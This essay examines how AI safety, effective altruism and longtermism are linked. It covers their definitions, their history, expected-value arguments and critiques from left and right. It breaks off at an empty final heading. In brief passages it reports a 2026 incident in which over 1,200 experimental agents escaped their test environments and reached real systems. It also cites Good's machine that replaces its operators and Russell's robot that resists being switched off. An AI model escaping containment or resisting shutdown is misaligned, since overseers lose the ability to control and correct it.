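# AI safety, effective altruism and longtermism: how they are related and why they are treated as one

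## What the three are and which ideas they share

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the far future, thousands or even millions of years from now, is among the most important things people alive today can do.

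AI safety is a field of work, effective altruism is a movement, and longtermism is a moral position. A person can take up any one of them alone, but many people have taken up two or all three, and public debate often treats them as a single cause. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that several Trump administration officials denounced effective altruism by name in September 2026 while arguing against AI regulation. Whether it makes sense to group the three together depends on what their supporters believe and how those beliefs rest on one another.

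### How their holders define them

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), a philosophy paper, describes AI safety research as work that "aims to ensure that AI systems do what we intend them to do". That includes work to stop a self-driving car from braking too late and work to stop a machine from seizing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley has a much narrower purpose, to "help prevent human extinction from the development of artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything.

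Both uses are current, partly for tactical reasons. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. They wanted to make their concern respectable by linking it to everyday engineering problems such as car crashes. The link became so well established that some of them later began to say "AI existential safety" to distinguish their original concern. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, also find two roots, an old fear of runaway machine intelligence and the recent spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. People still disagree about how much the term should cover.

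Effective altruism has something close to an official definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) divides it into an intellectual project, "the use of evidence and careful reasoning" to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and a practical project of acting on the answer. Under this definition, no one is obliged to give anything. MacAskill, who helped found the movement, left obligation out on purpose, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no duty of sacrifice in the definition. The philosopher Peter Singer had written that "we should do the most good we can", and many ordinary members seem closer to his view. When a 2017 survey asked 1,843 members to choose, 56.5 per cent called effective altruism a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent called it an opportunity. The sample was self-selected, so the figures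 are only suggestive, but a good part of the membership probably believes in an obligation that the official definition leaves out.

In MacAskill's thin version, effective altruism is a search for the best use of resources and is compatible with any moral view, so it implies nothing about AI by itself. People in the movement concluded by argument that AI safety should be near the top of their priorities, and they could in principle drop that conclusion and remain effective altruists.

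The definition does include one provisional commitment about value, the working assumption that good means wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. In MacAskill's precise version, two worlds are equally good if they contain exactly the same people and each person in the first can be paired with someone in the second who is just as well off. Read strictly, this makes it irrelevant when a person lives, which is a step towards longtermism. But the rule covers only worlds with the same people, so it leaves open whether a world with more happy people is better than one with fewer. Much of the case for caring about extinction depends on that question.

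Longtermism has a weaker and a stronger form. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in their introduction to the subject in *Essays on Longtermism*, define the weaker form as the view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority ...". Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key moral priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism's introductory page, *Longtermism*, bases the position on three ideas: future people matter morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and we can do things now that would make their lives go better or worse. A critic can accept the first two ideas but reject the third, arguing that nobody can predict what an action will do in a thousand years.

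Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong version as a thesis about particular decisions, such as how a society should spend money that can go to any cause, or which career a graduate should choose. They hold that in those decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits then than in the near future. The far future here starts about a hundred years from now. The thesis compares options, so a strong longtermist can agree that curing a disease today is very good while holding that something else is many times better.

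### The order of events up to 2016

People warned about intelligent machines long before anyone organised to reduce the danger. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts a timeline of such warnings in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines came to dominate the planet. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

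The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that later writers relied on. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good reasoned that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" of ability would follow, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity. Good thought it was crucial to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Most people cite Good's later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), for the remark that such a machine would be the last thing humans ever need to invent. According to an article in Gizmodo, writers who quote the remark usually leave out its condition, which is that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on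 building the machine early. By 1970, as Muehlhauser records, Good was proposing an association to discuss safeguards and explaining that an off switch was not enough, because the machine could recommend who its operators should be and in time replace them with robots.

MIRI also first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky recognised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem. The change must have begun near the start of that period, because the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists version 0.9 of a book-length treatment of the problem on 18 April 2001, and *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) dates version 1.0 to 15 June. This was a change in a belief about machines,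 and MIRI mentions no change of moral outlook.

Around the same time, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom placed this kind of worry in a category he called existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), first drafted in 2001, defines the term as a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper lists possible sudden ends in rough order of likelihood, with "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Bostrom's example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. His essay on astronomical waste followed in 2003. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to a small circle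 of enthusiasts for future technology, and Muehlhauser traces many of the ideas they later published to the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991.

Effective altruism began several years later, with a focus on charitable giving. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities they can find. According to MacAskill, seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" by vote on 3 December 2011, when they needed a name for the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of them, Nick Beckstead, argued in 2013 that what matters most is humanity's path over the very long run. So the longtermist idea was present in the movement almost from the beginning, though the public knew the movement mainly for its support of charities that fight poverty and disease.

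In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that brought together scattered arguments about AI. In a review for *Futures*, Brundage (2015) judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them at AI companies, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, and they asked how to stop it from knocking over vases or cheating on its own measure of success. They used ordinary machine learning terms and needed no premise about the far future. MacAskill credits effective altruists with giving "significant impetus and support" that year to making technical AI safety a mainstream area of research. The word "longtermism" came last, when MacAskill proposed it in October 2017. Until then people had used phrases like "people interested in x-risk reduction".

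This sequence shows that effective altruists did not invent the fear of AI. It does not show that the fear was ever free of longtermist reasoning, because that reasoning is older than its name. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 make longtermist arguments without using the term, though Good's and Turing's warnings do not rely on such arguments.

### The case for work on AI risk, taken apart

People who want more money or talent to go into reducing the danger from AI usually rely on five premises, often without separating them:

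1. Very capable AI is coming.
2. It could cause a catastrophe.
3. Work done now can lower that risk.
4. The harm would be bad enough to justify the cost of the work.
5. The work does more good than other uses of the same money.

Putting numbers on such a chain requires the idea of expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. By this measure it is as good as a project certain to save 100, even though it will probably save nobody.

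Greaves and MacAskill estimate at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, which covers the first two premises. For the third, they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. On those figures, spending $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. The value of that reduction depends on how many future lives are at stake. Their most restrictive figure is 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and on that figure $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. Their main estimate is 10^24, which allows for the settlement of space and for conscious digital beings, and on that figure $100 does as much good as saving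 a trillion lives. They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. They also show which assumptions would overturn the result. If there will be 10^14 future people, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and each billion dollars of spending removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money would save if spent on bednets. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but concede that the point is contentious. It is rightly contentious, because the estimate of how much risk a billion dollars removes is the least certain number in the calculation, and little beyond their judgement supports it.

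The premises that very capable AI is coming, that it could cause a catastrophe and that work now can help are all claims about AI and the people and institutions that build it. A utilitarian and a Catholic bishop could agree or disagree about them without discussing how much future generations matter. Turing and Good, for example, accepted the first two premises on technical grounds, and MIRI went from wanting AI sooner to fearing it because its founder changed his mind about how such machines would behave. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces today's disputes among researchers partly to a disagreement about AI itself. Some researchers think that autonomous systems beyond human control are likely if the technology keeps developing, while others think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

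Even people who share the fear of AI disagree about whether work done now can lower the risk. MIRI states that its own efforts failed, that a solution to the alignment problem is not on track, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until there is one. A person who believes this will put money into treaties and public campaigns and little into laboratories. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a more philosophical doubt, that the long-run effects of any action are too tangled for anyone to tell whether it helps or harms. They reply that funding AI safety aims at a particular effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. This reply answers the general doubt, but it is weaker against a specific account of how safety work backfires, such as by making AI products more attractive and so speeding up their development.

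### How bad the harm is, and whose lives count

Longtermism bears on the premise about harm. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the deaths of around eight billion people would plainly be a terrible loss. The philosophical question is whether the loss also includes all the people who would otherwise have been born.

On what philosophers call the impersonal view, additional good lives make an outcome better, so extinction is worse because it prevents them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create someone wrongs no one. Someone who holds this view still regards extinction as a disaster for the people who die in it, but doesn't count the absence of later generations as a further loss.

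*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) shows that the two views can lead to very different conclusions. It opens with an argument that seems to imply that a utilitarian should push technology forward as fast as possible. Bostrom takes the local supercluster to hold about 10^13 stars, and supposes that an advanced civilisation could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each. A human brain needs perhaps 10^17. The stars could therefore sustain about 10^38 simulated human lives at once, and if each lasts a century, every century of delay in settling them forfeits that many lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. If only biological people are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

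Then the argument turns. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. A slightly late start wastes a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One percentage point off the risk of never getting there is worth one per cent of the whole, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom accordingly concludes that a single percentage point of existential risk outweighs a delay of more than ten million years, and boils the utilitarian's task down to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" (Later writers have shifted the phrase. As *Astronomical waste*, an entry in a reference work on effective altruism, notes, they mostly use it for what extinction would destroy, while Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

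The conclusion holds only if value adds up across people and lives in the far future keep most of their weight. Greaves and MacAskill say the same of their own argument. Discounting future wellbeing merely because it is in the future would defeat that argument, even at a modest rate. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today.

Bostrom also considers what follows from a person-affecting view. Extinction in 2003 would have shortened six billion lives by an average of some 40 years. He ranks that alongside poverty, hunger and disease, as a very important concern but not one that outweighs all others. Preventing extinction becomes more important if there is even a 1 per cent chance that people now alive will live long enough to benefit from the wealth of an advanced civilisation, since each of them could then lose an immense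 future of their own. But those same people will die of old age if the technology comes too late. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has a reason for speed that the total utilitarian lacks, and must weigh it against safety.

The essay contains no estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Its argument is about the stakes and applies equally to engineered plagues. It also leaves room for a second way the far future could go wrong, which Greaves and MacAskill think should matter to most people whichever view they take. An AI that seized control, or a dictator who used AI to make a regime permanent, might still leave a vast future population but change how well it lived. On most person-affecting views, they argue, it is good to improve the lives in a future that will be populated in any case. They set aside the narrower person-affecting views on which outcomes with different people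 in them cannot be compared, because they find such views implausible.

This widens the appeal of longtermism. But in the takeover stories much of the later population may be AIs, so "a vast population either way" holds only if those AIs have experiences that matter. Good had recognised by 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that if machines cannot be conscious, a civilisation of them would be a "zombie world", busy and complex but with no one there to take an interest. In that case, a takeover that kills all humans amounts to extinction, and the two views of future people lead to different conclusions again.

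### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

A government that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, a company that hires a safety team and a student who finds the subject absorbing only need to think the work is worth doing. They don't have to show that it does more good than spending the money on bednets, for example. Effective altruists do have to compare it with the alternatives, because they aim to do the most good. Greaves and MacAskill make this comparison for an imagined graduate called Adam, who could train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and conclude that the second career is better in expectation.

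Effective altruists commonly approach such choices with a test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets, and so how large an increase one more dollar represents. The three multiply:

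good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good done per dollar. A huge problem therefore scores zero if no one can make progress on it, while a modest problem can score well if hardly anyone is working on it. An extra $1 million adds more than 3 per cent to a field that spends $30 million a year, but only about 0.03 per cent to one that spends $3 billion.

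AI safety did well on this test when the field was tiny. Greaves and MacAskill reported in 2021 that only one major foundation, Open Philanthropy, had the risks of superintelligence as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them. They call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and say they are not sure strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Of the five premises, then, only the claim that AI safety is a better use of money than the alternatives gets a little weaker with each new funder, even though the danger from AI may be just as great as before.

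Longtermism matters here too, because the comparison depends on the size of the harm. On Greaves and MacAskill's own cautious figures, $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that saves 0.008 lives, or one life for about $12,500. Rich countries pay far more than that to prevent a death on the roads, so the work still justifies its cost, but bednets save a life for about a third as much. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, saving a life through AI safety costs $1,250, which is less than with bednets, even without counting future people. That 1 per cent is the bottom of the range that Greaves and MacAskill report from expert surveys. On this reckoning, whether an effective altruist needs longtermism to favour AI safety depends on how dangerous AI is.

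The table shows how much each of the three relies on each idea. "Often uses" means many people involved appeal to the idea, although the definition does not require it.

| Idea | AI safety | Effective altruism | Longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause serious harm | Needs | Often uses | Often uses |
| Very capable AI is coming | Needs in the narrow sense; can do without in the broad one | Often uses | Often uses |
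| Work now can lower the risk from AI | Needs | Often uses | Often uses; needs only that something can improve the far future |
| Expected value | Often uses | Often uses | Often uses |
| Future people matter morally | Often uses | Often uses | Needs |
| Impersonal view of future people | Does without, though some arguments rest on it | Often uses | Often uses, above all for extinction |
| Comparing causes to find the most good per dollar | Does without, though some funders rely on it | Needs | Often uses; the strong version needs some such comparison |

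## The view that they are one movement

A critic can accept every line of that table and still think it leaves out what matters, because it compares only the ideas each of the three depends on. A person doesn't need to be a Protestant to oppose alcohol, but a history of the American temperance movement that left out the Protestant churches would explain very little. Critics on the left and on the right think roughly the same is true of a history of AI safety that leaves out effective altruism and longtermism. They point to the same donors, books and career paths, though they draw opposite lessons from them.

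### Seven ideologies under one name

The best-known argument for this view is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Gebru studies bias in AI systems and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres spent ten years in the movement the paper attacks, and much of Torres's work there was on AI safety.

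The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained at a public Truthdig event in July 2023, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that it began as a way to save space, because almost every name in the draft needed a list of affiliations after it. Nick Bostrom was the typical case. He was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement of the 1990s, and he worked closely with the leading modern cosmist. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he helped to found longtermism.

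The first four items on the list are nearly the same. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to radically enhance human beings. Extropianism, in Torres's account, was the first organised transhumanist movement, and singularitarianism is transhumanism that emphasises the moment when machines begin to improve themselves. Cosmism, which adds the settlement and re-engineering of space, is "transhumanism on steroids". So the thesis depends largely on whether rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism belong with transhumanism.

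The line of descent from eugenics also runs through transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres as dividing eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second grew out of genetic engineering and offered the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two because first-wave eugenicists developed it. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

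Gebru and Torres also claim that the old attitudes survive. They point to a preoccupation with IQ and to leading longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Gebru's institute, DAIR, writes on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and the like "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do most of what human minds can do.

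### One set of ideas behind the building and the warning

For AI safety, the most important part of the thesis is its claim about motives. In an interview published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres argued that profit is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. In Torres's account, Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but DeepMind's founders started the company because they had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either paradise or extinction. Torres describes the origins of OpenAI and Anthropic similarly. Torres also said in the interview that AI safety as a field "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement".

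On this view, the people who warn about AI and the people racing to build it belong to the same movement. Torres told the Truthdig audience that "doomers" and accelerationists imagine much the same future, with digital minds, settled galaxies and no death, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

There is good evidence that high hopes for technology and fear of extinction go together. MIRI began as an attempt to build smarter-than-human AI sooner, and Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste treats extinction as terrible because it would destroy such a good future. The combination is still common. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that it is not unusual for lab researchers to see perhaps a 10 per cent chance that their technology kills everybody. When Sun asks why they build it anyway, the more common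 answer is that if AI goes right, it will end disease and make the world better than ever. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, goes further and holds that the threat of apocalypse spurs people in the bundle to develop AGI first.

Gebru and Torres think the talk of safety has done damage by letting companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while they release unsafe products and escape blame for harm already done to workers and users. They propose building systems with a defined job, because engineers can test a program that diagnoses one disease, but nobody can design an adequate test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is also an argument about safety, and a reader can accept it without any view on eugenics.

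### What Ahmed and colleagues observed

In the same issue of First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's technology policy centre published a more sociological study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

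They examined how the community sustains itself in four places:

- career advice and web forums
- the forecasting of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

These feed one another. Ahmed and colleagues give a hypothetical example that approximates real careers. A student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes career advice that recommends work on AI risk, and gets a job at an AI company. There the former student reads safety research that colleagues have posted on the same forums, often without peer review. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and that they shared a small canon of books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord.

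Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside the universities and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. However, people can take part in the community without sharing its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

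A study like this is good at showing how ideas, people and money travel together. It can explain why companies and governments had staff working by 2023 on a worry that seemed marginal in 2015. It is much less good at showing how far the community and the field overlap. The researchers started in 2022 from the Future Fund's grants, and anyone who starts from the grants of an effective altruist foundation will find effective altruists. They would miss an engineer who tests the braking software of self-driving cars and has never opened the forums. They also chose to largely exclude parallel communities, such as AI ethics, so they cannot say which of these habits are unique to AI safety.

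Probably few of these practices are unique to AI safety. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea of an epistemic culture by studying particle physicists and molecular biologists, who also recruit students, circulate unreviewed papers and award prizes. So calling a field an epistemic community is not a criticism of its findings. Ahmed and colleagues go further when they call understanding this culture "crucial to evaluating these claims". We may well learn from the culture how much weight to give agreement within the community, but we can't learn from it whether a particular model will deceive its operators.

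Ahmed's interviews also suggest that there is one social world whose members don't all hold the same beliefs. She told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest", but not all identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Some people she met wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community.

### The version from the right

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his argument that Americans' distrust of AI is manufactured. Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Ten months later, administration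 officials denounced effective altruism by name in the campaign that Forlini covered.

Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gives through Open Philanthropy. She also names Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement is "a top down one". Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise.

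The map may be quite accurate and still not support the conclusion Sacks drew from it. China and the United States differ in censorship, economic growth and many other things that could affect poll results. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a sharper objection. He said most people who fear AI worry about the risks of cheating, bias and job loss, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had bought American opinion, the public would probably repeat the donors' message.

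On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published a more detailed charge. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, citing three events. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Within two days two congressmen had introduced bills, and within a week 1,300 employees of the leading American labs had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, writing in a resignation note that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the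 decade" (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*).

Wang supports the charge with personal and financial ties. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the open letter organisational support. Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. From 2024 to 2025, Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Both congressmen had accepted donations that Wang attributes to Anthropic.

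Hedley's connection to effective altruism is real and long-standing, but the rest of the argument is weaker. The Future Fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley's time as a director at Longview. The Roots of Progress Institute exists to champion technological progress, so a connection to it is poor evidence of a conspiracy to slow that progress. The claim that the response was premeditated needs the most support, since the trigger was a security failure in OpenAI's own systems. People who knew one another and had feared such an event for years would also have moved quickly when it came. Career histories can't distinguish between these two explanations; that would take something like a message or a plan from before 21 July. The friendships of two organisers also don't explain why 1,300 people signed.

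By the same method, the accusers would also count as one movement. Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, and Sacks once edited it and then worked with Thiel at PayPal. These ties have no bearing on whether Wang is right.

### Where the critics agree and where they contradict each other

Both camps describe a dense network with a few very rich donors, its own nonprofits and a growing presence in government. They also share some objections to effective altruism's morals. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the idea had bothered her from the start because it was abstract and did not connect people with those around them. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), first published in the magazine Compact, makes a conservative version of this complaint, that effective altruists treat loving one's own child more than a distant stranger as "an evolutionary defect".

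But the critics disagree about whom the network serves. Gebru and Torres argue that warnings of doom help the companies racing to build AGI. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) said in its full title that the purpose was to create policies favouring Silicon Valley, and noted that the head of the RAND think tank, a prominent effective altruist, had joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Sacks thinks the network is stifling the industry and that its money is behind the campaign for strict rules, whereas Ahmed told Overthink in 2024 that the people who want to stop AI altogether were "not particularly well funded". While Sacks frames AI policy as a race with China, Ahmed complains that the AI safety community has already accepted that framing, so much so that it would prefer a dangerous AGI to come from America.

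Each side can find examples because the network contains groups that want opposite things. Some campaign for a pause, while Open Philanthropy, as Roytburg notes, has funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes it hard to treat the network as one movement with one programme. Torres's bundle is wider still, since it includes Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, as well as Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped. The label is therefore of very little use for predicting what someone it covers will do.

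Some scholars group these ideas into one movement by defining its terms too broadly. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) counts Andreessen's argument for faster AI development as longtermist because he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". But he was referring to deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now, so one can reach or reject his conclusion without considering the far future.

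### From shared origins to shared beliefs

Even if the history is entirely right and today's AI safety field grew out of the bundle, that origin does not show that the field's claims are false, or that a person who accepts one of them must accept the rest.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Galton, the founder of eugenics, also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to expose racial bias in algorithms. Few people would doubt those researchers' results because of Galton's eugenics. Some critics do reason this way about AI. Bristow and colleagues record AI ethics researchers who argue that the bundle's influence undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Sacks makes the same kind of argument, but about donors instead of eugenicists. In response, Adelstein told Roytburg that the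 fact that some wealthy people agree about a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

The reply is sound, but origins still matter because people outside the field often have to rely on its members' judgement, and so need to know how those members came to join. If students join because *Superintelligence* convinced them, a survey showing that most of them fear superintelligence is weak evidence that the fear is justified. The study by Ahmed and colleagues is strongest on this point. Duncan makes a similar point about the rationalist community when he argues that its record of abuse and bad judgement matters now that its alumni are asking for public trust. Such arguments are a reason to check the community's claims independently, and readers who do so have little further need of the history.

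The case for inferring the whole bundle of beliefs from one of them is weaker. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that Gebru and Torres noticed some shared assumptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that people should choose their leaders by voting. Someone new to American politics would need to be told this, but it would still be a mistake to infer a voter's view on taxes from a belief in elections. Brennan accuses Torres of a similar mistake. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

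Gebru came close to conceding this at the Truthdig event. She said that transhumanism describes the first half of the acronym and that the second half need not be transhumanist, though she saw a habit of utilitarian maximising throughout. This weakens the thesis considerably. If the connection to eugenics is through transhumanism, it does not automatically extend to an effective altruist who has no wish to transcend the human body. Torres added that people need not be utilitarians to be transhumanists, effective altruists or longtermists, although many are. That leaves a set of overlapping groups with strong historical ties, which is much less than a single ideology.

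Brennan thinks the quarrel is about facts. On this view, whether a person puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it", Brennan writes. That seems right for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at several per cent. It goes too far when the chance is very small, because the weight given to future people can then decide whether the work is worth doing.

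Torres's boldest claim, made to Hendrix, is that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI ...". But the founders of AI research proposed in 1955 to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the modern transhumanist movement took shape. Gebru sees eugenicist undertones in that generation too, but the ambition still came before most of the seven ideologies, so those cannot have been its source. The ideologies may have done much to revive it around 2010, when DeepMind began and few respectable scientists would have used the term "AGI".

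### People who reached the worry from outside

The fear of intelligent machines is also older than the bundle. Like Turing and Good, Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, expressed it early. He warned in a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that as machines improve, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Torres could reply that Wiener founded no field of AI safety, and that the institutions which did came out of the movement. That is largely true of the institutions, though the worry itself predates the movement.

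Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent living AI researchers, have given reasons for concern about AI that do not depend on longtermism. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He had revised his estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away", he told the New York Times. "Obviously, I no longer think that." Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, wrote in 2024 that "nobody currently knows" how to make an AGI "behave morally, or at least behave as intended by its developers". He has often said that he was moved to act by concern for people alive now, his children and grandchild.

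Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, starts from an engineering problem. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His argument concerns the consequences of giving a machine a fixed objective and doesn't involve the number of future people or the best use of charitable money.

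Hinton, Russell and Bengio all have links to the movement. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's research centre at Berkeley its main early grant in 2016, and in 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by a nonprofit that the same funder supported. A determined critic could count them as part of the movement on that basis. But Hinton and Russell were well known in AI decades before effective altruism got its name, and Bengio was well established by then too, so the recruitment path that Ahmed and colleagues describe does not explain how they came to AI safety. If the movement's arguments helped persuade them, those arguments can persuade people who never adopted its other beliefs.

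## The view that AI safety needs neither of the others

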